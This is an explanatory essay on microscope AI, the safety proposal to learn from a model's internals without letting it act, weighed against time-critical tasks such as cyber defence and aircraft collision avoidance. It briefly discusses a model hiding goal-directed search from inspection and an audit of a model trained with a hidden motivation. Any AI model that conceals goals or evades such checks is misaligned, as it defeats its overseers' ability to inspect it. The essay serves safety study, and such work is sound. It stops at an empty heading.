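# Microscope AI and time-critical tasks

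## Microscope AI and the time it takes to understand

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting the benefit of a powerful AI model without letting the model act. Developers train a model on a large body of data, researchers look inside it to find out what it has learned, and people use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The model doesn't run machines, trade shares, or answer questions.

The idea of microscope AI comes from AI safety research, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A model that never acts has far fewer ways to do damage. But the approach is slow, because people have to extract the model's knowledge, understand it and then use it. Some tasks have to be done sooner than that. Someone fending off a cyberattack, for example, may have only minutes. A developer or a country that relied on microscope AI alone might then lose to one that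 let its AI systems act. How serious that danger is depends on how many important tasks have such deadlines, and on how much of the understanding people can do in advance.

### What the proposal involves

The idea developed around Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. These are set by training, not written by people, and nobody can tell at a glance what they do.) Olah credits Nick Cammarata with coining the term, and the researchers Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gave the first full account of the proposal as a safety strategy. It is Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, written after much discussion with him, and Olah called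 it a pretty accurate description.

Hubinger reports Olah's complaint that people worried about AI safety seemed to have accepted that someone must build agents, which are AI systems that take actions without a person approving each one. Part of the worry about agents comes from how training works. Training favours models that get good results on the examples they meet, and a model can get good results by running its own search, comparing possible actions and picking those that lead towards some goal. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020), Hubinger uses the example of a model that learns to solve mazes. It might learn to plan routes to the end of the maze, as its developers intended, or to something else that happened to go together with reaching the end during training. Developers can't tell which by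 watching the model until it meets a maze in which the two goals are in different places.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already suggested a milder alternative to agents in 2011. People would use this "tool AI" to get answers or advice, but would decide and act themselves. His example, which the writer Gwern quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

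With microscope AI, people learn from the knowledge inside a model instead of using its output. Olah likes to explain this with Google Translate, which most people know as a tool for translating sentences. To translate well, the model must have learned a great deal about languages, but the user sees none of that. A microscope would be an interface to this linguistic knowledge. A linguist might use it to learn, say, how two languages divide up the same range of meanings, and could then write a better dictionary with the model switched off. This may take the linguist months, whereas the tool translates a sentence in a second.

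Olah had made the underlying point in an earlier essay on visualising neural networks. A researcher who works out what a network has learned also learns something about the data, and so about the world the data describe. He compared this to looking through a telescope, which teaches people a little about the telescope and, more remarkably, something about the stars.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a two-step procedure. First, developers train a predictive model on whatever they want to understand. The model only has to guess missing or future data, such as the next word of a text. During training, they check the inside of the model to verify that it isn't performing any optimization, meaning that it isn't searching for actions or plans that would serve a goal. If they find such a search, they stop. Second, they study what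 the model has learned about the data and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

Both steps rest on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes its most ambitious form as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypotheses. If a test fails, they improve the breakdown or the hypotheses and try again. Sharkey and colleagues also use "microscope AI" more loosely than Olah did, for any use of interpretability to discover knowledge, including work that drew new chess concepts out of AlphaZero, a program trained to play the game. The stricter sense, in which the model never acts, is the one that matters for safety.

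The check in the first step is hard. A model that predicts the world well may have to predict what a clever person will do next, and Hubinger thought it quite likely that any model that can identify the best action for someone must be running some sort of optimization. He left open whether there is a sensible line between modelling and optimizing. Even if there is, the tools have to detect the optimization before the model can hide it.

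Recent results suggest that such checks are improving from a low base. The AI company Anthropic tested a new method on a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation, which showed up as dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor using the method uncovered the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without seeing the training data that had planted it. With other tools, the figure was under 3 percent. Hubinger's check is a somewhat different task, since it looks for any goal-directed search and doesn't need to identify the goal, so these results are only a rough guide to how well it would work. They still suggest that an inspection by a microscope's developers isn't enough reason to assume it is safe.

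### Which jobs it could do

Olah mostly agreed with Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools, and he generally agreed that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive, so he put most of his hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. He still saw an outside chance for microscope AI if the machine learning field turned away from agents, or if one coalition of developers got far enough ahead that it could use a slower method.

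Hubinger's 2020 overview divided the concern about competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build the system without losing that lead. He thought the prospects for this were fairly good, because developers already knew how to train strong predictors, though he couldn't say how expensive it would be to extract what the predictors had learned. Performance competitiveness is whether a safer kind of AI can do the jobs for which people would otherwise use a more dangerous kind. Hubinger called this perhaps the biggest question mark over microscope AI, since all it produces is better-informed people.

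He thought microscope AI would have a good chance if the main use of advanced AI turned out to be high-level decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher. An organisation makes few decisions of that kind and wants each of them to be good. Keeping a person in charge of them is a fairly small drawback by comparison, and improving that person's understanding might be enough. He added that a human decision-maker might even be an advantage, because other people may find a human easier to negotiate or work with.

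Hubinger thought microscope AI was unlikely to provide very fine motor control and would not help with low-level decisions at volumes "where it's too expensive to hire a human". He suggested that people might get around both limits by using the knowledge from a microscope to safely build other systems that could do such work.

The objection about low-level decisions concerns quantity, though it is easy to confuse with an objection about speed. Suppose a bank has to sort ten million old payment records by the end of next year. No single record is urgent, but the bank can't afford ten million careful human judgements. A power-plant operator, by contrast, might face one decision in ten years and have twenty seconds to make it. The plant could afford a dozen operators on duty, but none of them could start and finish a study of a neural network in twenty seconds. Microscope AI could fail the bank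 and the plant for different reasons, so a remedy for one problem need not help with the other. Cheaper labour, for example, would help the bank sort its records but wouldn't give the operator more time.

Hubinger, who found microscope AI interesting and worth considering, said in the Future of Life Institute interview that it might not be sufficient for fine-grained manipulation or for jobs that need "very, very quick response times", and gave AIs managing a factory as an example. He thought it probably would be sufficient for long-term, careful decision-making. His remark was brief, and he gave no figure for the response times that would rule it out.

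In Hubinger's 2019 account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the insights from a microscope inform action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". The proposal therefore did not require a person to deliberate at the moment of action, only that something other than the model under study should act.

### How long understanding takes

The comprehension delay is the time between training a model and people understanding the relevant part of what it learned. Olah's description of interpretability suggests that this delay could be long. He compared interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable code, and said the code might be as large as the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system). He believed that people could understand it with a lot of effort.

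He also hypothesized that models would contain crisper concepts as they improved up to about human level, as he had already found with image classifiers. Beyond that point, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become more alien, so people would have to work harder and harder to understand them. If he is right, the delay will be longest for the knowledge furthest from what people already know, which is also where a microscope would be most useful.

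Few measurements exist of how long it takes to understand a model. Anthropic used what it called an AI microscope to trace how one of its Claude models handles short pieces of text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that researchers needed a few hours to understand the mechanisms behind a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. This is at best a rough guide, because learning what a model has absorbed about a subject such as turbine failure differs from working out how it handles one sentence. It might take far longer or, with a well-chosen question, less time.

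The method from 2026 makes reading a model much faster by turning the numbers inside it at a given moment into ordinary sentences. Older tools produced complex objects that only trained researchers could read. One copy of the model writes a description of the numbers, a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that description, and training favours descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. But the descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic reads them for broad themes and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every internal state it reads. Someone about to act on a finding in an emergency would want it checked, and checking still takes time.

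Sharkey and colleagues (2025) noted that most scientists could not use microscope AI, because it takes expertise in machine learning and interpretability, as well as enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a significant new pattern. They expected automation to ease this. Meanwhile, two leading teams have moved away from the most ambitious version of the research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Some of the resulting tools may also be useful for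 microscope AI, but neither team has made fully understanding a model its main goal, so it would be optimistic to expect the time needed to understand one to shrink to minutes as a by-product.

### A test for deadlines

A time-critical task loses most of its value unless someone acts before a deadline, which may be fixed or set by an adversary. Neither Olah nor Hubinger gave a rule for which of these tasks microscope AI can handle, but a simple one follows from the order of the steps. Let *E* be the time it takes to extract the relevant knowledge from the model, *U* the time people need to understand it, *A* the time it takes to act on it, and *D* the time between the start of the event and the deadline. The comprehension delay is *E* + *U*.

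If people discover what they need to know only once the event has begun, everything has to fit inside the deadline:

*E* + *U* + *A* ≤ *D*

If they can gain the knowledge beforehand, the study may take years, provided that it ends before the event starts. Then only the action counts:

*A* ≤ *D*

*A* includes the time people take to notice that the event has begun and recognise what kind of event it is. It can be far shorter if they have a prepared response, meaning a rule, program or plan that they check in advance and can carry out quickly. If the event involves something newer than the model's training data, the model can't already contain the facts about it. Developers would have to train on fresh data first, and *E* includes that time.

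A company might have a year to choose the site of a new plant. If extraction takes two months, understanding three, and the decision itself two, the company can start from nothing when the question comes up and finish in seven months. Most of the decisions that Hubinger thought suitable for microscope AI are of this sort.

For Hubinger's factory, the answer depends on what the microscope is for. Suppose a machine must shut down within half a second of a fault. A person who consults the microscope's findings at that moment fails the test, however good the findings are. But engineers can learn long in advance which vibrations come before a fault, and write an ordinary program that cuts the power when it detects them. *A* is then a few milliseconds, and the factory passes.

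An intruder breaks into a hospital's network by a method that nobody has seen before, and will lock the patient records in ten minutes. If the defenders must understand the method to stop the attack, and extraction and understanding together take three hours, they will be far too late. Tools ten times as fast would cut this to eighteen minutes, which is still too slow. Tools twenty times as fast would cut it to nine minutes, leaving one minute to act.

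The last example is a health ministry that has three weeks to respond to a new infectious disease. It could have learned much of what it needs from a model years earlier, such as how diseases of that family spread and which measures slow them. Other facts, such as how dangerous this particular strain is, don't exist in any data until people fall ill. The ministry can therefore satisfy the second inequality for the general measures and fail the first for the details. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the harm the general measures prevent.

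## The view that microscope AI is too slow where speed decides the outcome

A hospital with ten minutes to stop an intruder is the sort of case that makes people doubt microscope AI. A few such cases wouldn't sink the proposal, since every safety method is bad at something. The more serious claim is that these cases decide the things people care about most, so that anyone who only studies models will lose to someone who lets them act. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

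1. Some decisions have deadlines shorter than the comprehension delay.
2. Those decisions settle who is safe or who wins.
3. People can't prepare for them in advance.
4. Nobody can stop others from using fast agents.

If all four are true, a developer or country that relies on microscope AI alone will end up unsafe or beaten. This argument is a reconstruction, though several writers have made parts of it, mostly while discussing tool AI.

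The premises have to be true of the same decisions. A hospital may face an urgent attack it has rehearsed for, or an unforeseen change in the law that it has a year to adapt to. Neither is much of a problem for microscope AI. An event that is urgent, important and impossible to prepare for is a problem, because *E* + *U* is longer than *D* and nobody could have finished the study beforehand.

For natural disasters, the argument doesn't need its last premise, about other people's agents, because a neighbouring country's use of agents doesn't make a flood rise faster. In a contest, the deadline is often short because other sides use agents. Many deadlines would be longer if every side had to wait for human understanding.

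Later sections test the premises separately. The view that people can turn their understanding into ordinary software challenges the premise about preparation. The view that a lead or a mixed strategy is enough challenges the premise about other people's agents. The section on scientific research covers how many valuable tasks have short deadlines, and the section on cyber defence covers how much defenders can prepare. The section on emergencies and military crises covers whether the faster side ends up safer. The section on rival AI systems covers whether anyone can stop others from using agents and, if not, whether a slower defender must lose.

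### Software that doesn't wait for people

The dispute over speed goes back to Karnofsky (2012), who criticised a research group in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the argument that the goals were safe. He preferred tool AI, which calculates but does not act. Programmers can separate calculation from action in most software, so he thought tool AI "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI.

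Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that most software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control automatically, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that interact with them, but these are a small part of all software. In the rest, Yudkowsky argued, human advice usually costs too much or adds too little.

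Trading became the standard counterexample to tool AI. Commenters on Karnofsky's post pointed out that a tool could advise human traders, but fully automatic traders would act before them. One commenter added that people working with software still dominated slower kinds of trading, but guessed that the range of trading they dominated was shrinking.

Most of Yudkowsky's other examples are prepared responses, though. Engineers worked out how cars skid and then wrote a controller that reacts in a fraction of a second, without making plans or needing a powerful AI model. The list is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every action, but a weaker argument against barring only the most powerful model from acting, since simpler software can do the fast work.

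Karnofsky didn't insist on permanent human approval either. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he described a program that prints a policy in readable form. People question the program about the policy's likely effects, adjust the program until the policy seems safe, and carry out the policy by other means. He wrote that once they have done this often enough to trust the results, "more automation may be called for". Because a policy specifies what to do in many different situations, people could in principle spend weeks approving a trading policy that then runs in microseconds.

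Yudkowsky raised another difficulty, which also affects decisions that don't seem urgent. People may be unable to check a plan no matter how long they have. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason for the move is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. With microscope AI, people act only on what they understand, so they don't have to trust answers they can't check, but they need time to reach that understanding. If some knowledge takes decades to understand, *U* is decades, and even a choice with a deadline five years away becomes a time-critical task.

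### What a person costs the loop

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* turned the trading example into a general case against tool AI. Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools at both acting and learning. The argument about acting uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it is sped up.

Call the time that a process now takes 1. Engineers speed up a share *p* of that time by a factor *s*, so this part now takes *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

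*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If engineers can speed up only a tenth of the process, the most they can gain is 1/0.9, or about 11 percent more output. (Gwern gives the limit as 10 percent, which is the time saved.)

In Gwern's example, a person who oversees a trading algorithm accounts for half of the time each decision takes. Then *p* is 0.5, and improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions. Suppose a decision takes two minutes, one for the AI to analyse the situation and one for the person to approve its answer. As the AI gets faster, the times change as follows:

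| Speed-up of the AI (*s*) | Time with the person | Overall speed-up (*S*) | Time without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 seconds | 1 | 60 seconds |
| 10 | 66 seconds | 1.82 | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 60.6 seconds | 1.98 | 0.6 seconds |

At the start, removing the person would only double the speed. Once the AI is ten times as fast, removing the person would make the decision 11 times as fast, and once it is a hundred times as fast, 101 times. So theressure to remove the person grows as the AI gets faster. Gwern expects firms to do it even if the AI is worse than the person in many other respects. *Where AI Provides Value* (2025) similarly argues that AI will often be no more accurate or fair than a human, but people may still use it because it is faster. For example, humans can sharpen a blurry picture well if they have the time, but they are too slow to do it for large images or videos.

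In a recent case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the training setup for GPT-2, an early language model, by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found fine adjustments that he had overlooked. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever they have an objective measure of success. His case is good evidence that people can be a serious bottleneck. But his task had no deadline, and his slower work would still have been useful if he had finished it a month later.

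A person in the loop can also make the results worse. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to the program and choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because an opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a misclick. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings for the program before the game. This fits Gwern's conclusion less well, since it suggests that people can still help if they do their thinking beforehand.

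On this view, microscope AI does much worse than tool AI if people have to study the model while a decision waits. Someone using a tool might need a minute to approve a suggestion. Suppose that studying a model takes ten days, nine of which researchers spend thinking about what they have found. Unlimited computing power would save at most one day. Only a faster way of understanding, or AI that did part of the researchers' thinking, could shorten the other nine.

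### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's other argument is that a system learns better if it can act. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it sees the answers only at random points, it needs roughly a thousand of them to place the change to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it can choose the points, it needs only ten, because it can ask about the middle, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Real problems are messier, but Gwern gives many examples in which a system gains by choosing its own data or experiments.

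One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in the human games. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only report its answer, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also leaves out safety, which is the reason for preferring a tool.

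A model that only predicts tends to have gaps where its data are thin. Go programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to certain hopeless strategies, because good players don't try them and the games contain no examples. Likewise, the records of a power grid cover thousands of ordinary days and very few near-collapses, because operators work hard to avoid them. Engineers who study a model of those records may learn a great deal about ordinary days but too little about emergencies to prepare responses to them.

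However, Gwern uses the word "action" broadly, to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on and the choice of settings for training. A predictive model can make the first kind of choice without searching for plans, and its developers can automate the second. They would still give up having the model run its own experiments in the world. They could partly make up for this by letting a model explore inside a simulator and then studying it without deploying it, much as researchers have studied AlphaZero. But this training rewards the model for pursuing a goal, so the model would probably fail Hubinger's check for optimization. Developers may therefore have to choose between a model with fewer gaps in its knowledge and one that is safer to train.

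Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a safety researcher who has criticised most of the usual reasons for interpretability research, made a related objection to microscope AI. He argued that people can already find plainly written facts with an ordinary text search. Discovering new facts takes experiments or active thinking, and a model that does those things is no longer a microscope. That leaves facts that are only implicit in the training data. Segerie doubted that people could get these out of a model, because he thought interpretability had taught them little about the world so far. He also suspected that a model able to reach deep truths without exploring would have to be more capable than one that explored, and so perhaps too dangerous. He called this reasoning fuzzy and said he was quite uncertain about it.

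The weak point in Segerie's objection is that the model doesn't have to do the exploring. Scientists run experiments and publish the results, and a model that learns from thousands of their papers may pick up a pattern that no single team could have seen. In Olah's example, Google Translate similarly learned about languages from the work of human translators. But people can't explore at machine speed. If an attacker's program changes its behaviour in response to each defence, the defenders may have to experiment to find out what works. An agent could try hundreds of defences while a human team was still discussing the first. So Segerie's objection, like the argument from speed, is most serious when the important facts don't exist until the event is under way.

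### When a limit on speed becomes a missed deadline

Amdahl's law gives the number of times faster a process can become, but whether the process meets a fixed deadline depends on how many seconds people need, whatever share of the total those seconds make up. In the two-minute example, AI that is ten times as fast brings the decision down to 66 seconds. That is soon enough if a boiler will burst in 90 seconds, even though a system without a human approver would need only 6. If the boiler will burst in 40 seconds, faster AI can't help, because the person alone takes a minute.

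In a contest, however, the other side's speed can set the deadline. A trader has to accept an attractive offer before anyone else does. If rivals cut their time from 66 seconds to 6, the deadline falls to 6 seconds, and a trader who still takes 66 will miss it. High-frequency trading is therefore a very good example for Gwern and Yudkowsky, but it is a poor guide to boilers, floods and epidemics, because better AI doesn't make those happen faster.

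The limit also applies only when a person takes part in the response, and nobody does in the factory with the automatic shutdown. If its engineers study the model for 90 days and their rule then runs a million times, they have spent about eight seconds of study per run, but none of that time delays a shutdown. While the rule is running, *p* is 1, and any improvement in the program's speed makes the whole response faster.

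An opponent who discovers the rule will look for a way around it. When the rule stops working, people have to study the problem, write a new rule and test it. Amdahl's law applies to this cycle of revision, however fast each rule runs. A side that revises its rules once a month may do badly against one whose agents revise theirs every hour, even if both sides' programs react within a millisecond. The argument from speed is therefore more convincing when opponents adapt than when a danger is merely sudden.

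Much of the remaining evidence is about economic pressure. Segerie's first complaint about microscope AI, citing Gwern, is that it goes against almost every economic incentive, and he is probably right about the incentives. Gwern points out that people want to make money, rather than get excellent advice about which shares to buy in the next few microseconds. But this is mainly a prediction about what people will choose. Hubinger defined performance competitiveness partly by whether a proposal would "fill the economic niches that people want AGI to fill", and a developer can fail to fill many of those niches without being in any danger. A trading firm that keeps a person in the loop loses business to faster firms, but it doesn't follow that the firm, or anyone else, is less safe. Faster trading has also led to accidents, such as the losses at Knight Capital.

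Losing business could still become a safety problem, because developers who sell agents may earn more, buy more computing power, and eventually build systems against which a cautious developer has no defence. This would probably take years and would happen only if nobody intervened. Gwern concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters, and worries about many systems failing together might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. Hubinger goes further in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, writing that "no universal law" compels people to build agents. Agents seem to be the default largely because many people who think about advanced AI see them as the shortest path to it.

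Karnofsky considered a version of this worry in 2012, when people told him that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That remedy looks harder now. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be "no temporal gap" before powerful agents are in use at scale, and notes that several competing organisations are developing and deploying AI. A cautious country should therefore expect other people's agents to be common. Whether it needs its own agents depends on how much harm hostile ones could do before its people or their prepared defences could respond.

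## The view that understanding can be prepared in advance and run as ordinary software

The factory's engineers could study the danger at their own pace and have ordinary software respond when it arose. If the same approach works for the most important decisions, the argument from speed fails because its third premise, that people can't prepare for those decisions, is false.

Hubinger allowed for this possibility when he suggested that insights might guide action automatically or help people build other systems safely, but he didn't explain how anyone would turn an insight into a working system.

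### From a finding to a program

Suppose a water company wants to limit the damage when a main bursts. It trains a model on ten years of pressure readings, and researchers study how the model predicts bursts. They find that it relies on a sharp fall in pressure at one sensor, followed within two seconds by a smaller fall at the next. Engineers confirm this on a test pipe and write a short program that closes the valves on either side of the burst when it detects the pattern. They run the program on old records to count the false alarms, and prove that no readings can make it cut off the hospital's water. Then they install it and let it close valves without human approval.

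Only one finding comes from the model, and the rest is ordinary engineering. The program would work just as well if a plumber had made the same finding. This is good for safety, because the engineers can check the finding against real pipes instead of trusting the model.

The work still has to finish in time. Let *B* be the time it takes to build, check and install the program, and *N* the time between the start of the study and the event. Besides acting before the deadline, a prepared response then has to meet a second condition:

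*E* + *U* + *B* ≤ *N*

If extraction and understanding take four months and building the software takes eight, the company needs a year's notice, after which it can respond in seconds. Having less notice isn't a disaster when events keep happening, because the company suffers the first year's bursts but limits the damage from all the later ones. A single decisive attack is different because there may be no later ones to defend against.

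### How ACAS X prepares for a collision

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a well-documented example of preparing slowly in advance so that software can act quickly. Its engineers wrote their own mathematical model of how aircraft and pilots behave, rather than getting their knowledge by looking inside a trained network, as in microscope AI. ACAS X therefore shows how people can turn knowledge into a fast response, but it is not evidence that they can get that knowledge from a neural network.

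TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, has been in wide use since the 1990s. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, tells them to climb or descend, or not to. Engineers wrote its logic by hand as a large collection of rules, and even a small change to one can have effects that are hard to predict. ACAS X replaces most of this logic with a table of numbers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how to calculate the table.

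The engineers first describe each encounter as a state. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists five variables for the versions that give vertical instructions: the difference in altitude, the climb rate of each aircraft, the time until the two are dangerously close horizontally, and the previous instruction to the pilot. Dividing these variables into steps can give as many as 10 million states. The engineers also estimate how likely each state is to lead to any other a moment later, allowing for pilots who respond late and other aircraft that change course.

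Then they assign a very large penalty to a near collision. They assign small penalties to alerting the pilot and to strengthening or reversing an earlier instruction, because pilots lose trust in a system that interrupts them needlessly. The aim is to find the policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, with the lowest expected penalty.

To find it, a computer uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Let *C*(*s*) be the lowest expected cost from state *s* onwards, *c*(*s*, *a*) the immediate cost of action *a*, and Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) the probability that this action leads to state *s′*. Then:

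*C*(*s*) = the minimum over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *C*(*s′*)]

The sum runs over all the states that could come next. The computer already knows their costs, because it started at the end.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 and an alert as a loss of 1. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 10,000 with one, staying quiet has an expected loss of 10 and alerting has an expected loss of 2, so the policy is to alert. If the chance without an alert is 1 in 20,000, staying quiet has an expected loss of 0.5, so the policy is to stay quiet, because any alert has a loss of at least 1.

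In the 2012 version, this calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft once a second. Since its sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible states, weights the values in the table by how likely each state is, and picks the action with the lowest average. This takes very little computation. In simulations, the collision risk was 47 percent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, and there were 40 percent fewer alerts.

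The calculation was by far the quickest part of the preparation. Katz and colleagues report that the developers spent 15 months tuning the system, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, and then ran a nine-month trial across the United States. The design also had to go through standards committees and regulators. For a system like this, *B* lasts years, and better tools for understanding neural networks would do little to shorten it.

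Even a prepared response can be too slow. On an airliner, ACAS X chooses the manoeuvre but the pilot carries it out. Kochenderfer and colleagues give a simplified example in which pilots always take five seconds to respond. With less than five seconds left, the best policy is to give no alert, because *A* is longer than *D*.

### What the checks found

Engineers can examine a finished table for as long as they like before anyone relies on it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, examined the table for a version of ACAS X still in development. They couldn't verify it directly because the system also estimates values between the table's entries, which gave them more than 29 million regions to analyse.

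Instead, they first worked out the conditions under which an instruction is safe, and proved them correct with a proof-checking program. They counted an instruction as safe if the two aircraft would never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot followed the instruction within a set delay.

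They then compared the instructions in the tables with these conditions at 648 billion points, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. There were far more points than the 10 million states because they described the horizontal motion with three variables instead of one countdown. They proved the safety conditions, but they called the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because it did not cover the space between the points and assumed perfect sensors.

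The strictest condition was that an instruction must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, and the researchers checked this at 196 billion of the points. At about 15 billion of these, ACAS X gave an instruction that failed the condition when another would have passed. The system can correct itself a second later, so these failures are less serious than they sound. When the researchers allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion points still failed, depending on what they assumed about the pilot. Not all of those were dangerous, because the conditions were stricter than necessary.

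But some of the faults were real. In one case, ACAS X instructed a climbing pilot not to climb, which would have caused a near collision unless the system changed the instruction in time. If the pilot had ignored it, the aircraft would have passed safely. The developers had already found this fault in simulations and were fixing it. Prepared responses have the considerable advantage that people can check them for mistakes at billions of points before any passenger depends on them.

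This advantage can shrink as a policy grows, as it did with ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu also gives horizontal instructions, which require five tables of nearly 90 million states each. The tables take up several gigabytes, too much for the computers on many such aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks did as well as the original table in simulation.

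Other researchers proved that some of these networks had sensible properties, such as commanding a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But proving a property of single instructions doesn't show that a whole encounter will be safe, because each turn changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and another that flew straight.

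Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched the tables 92 to 99 percent of the time where the right action was to do nothing, but only 57 to 70 percent of the time where the aircraft had to turn. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a weak left turn can do almost as well as a strong one. Even so, the networks had good average results despite differing widely from the tables in the rare cases for which the system exists. A microscope team that turns its findings into software should test the program in the form in which it will run, and concentrate on emergencies.

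### Tegmark and Omohundro's verified code

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose a more ambitious plan in *Provably safe systems* (2023). AI would discover useful algorithms, and people would then run them as "proof-carrying code". This is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what the software must and must not do.

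Their plan has four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and AI would do most of the rest. They suggest getting the algorithm out of a neural network either by having the AI write out its own knowledge as code or by having a second AI study the network's internals. They worry that the first method might work only for systems already as intelligent as people, which could be too late.

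Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. Training can improve a network through many tiny adjustments, which isn't possible when searching through programs. Once training has found a good algorithm, they see no reason why ordinary software would run it less well. If they are right, people could use a network's skill without running the network or losing speed.

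Their plan would also reduce the time people spend on understanding. A proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check, and one proof checker they mention is only 300 lines long. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the code or the proof. Even an untrustworthy AI could write those, because a false proof would fail the check. The plan's safety therefore comes from the proof, whereas microscope AI's comes from people's understanding.

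AI has become much better at proving theorems since 2023, so that part of the plan now looks more realistic. Extracting the algorithm from the network is more doubtful, because two leading interpretability teams have turned away from full reverse engineering. There is also little evidence that converting a network to ordinary code would lose nothing. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that older methods beat neural networks at basic tasks such as estimating values between known points, but those tasks are much simpler than what a large language model does.

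The specification may be the hardest part. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a program that perfectly meets this specification would let in a thief with a stolen password. Similarly, the properties researchers proved about the collision-avoidance networks were not enough to ensure safety.

### Understanding the world but not the best policy

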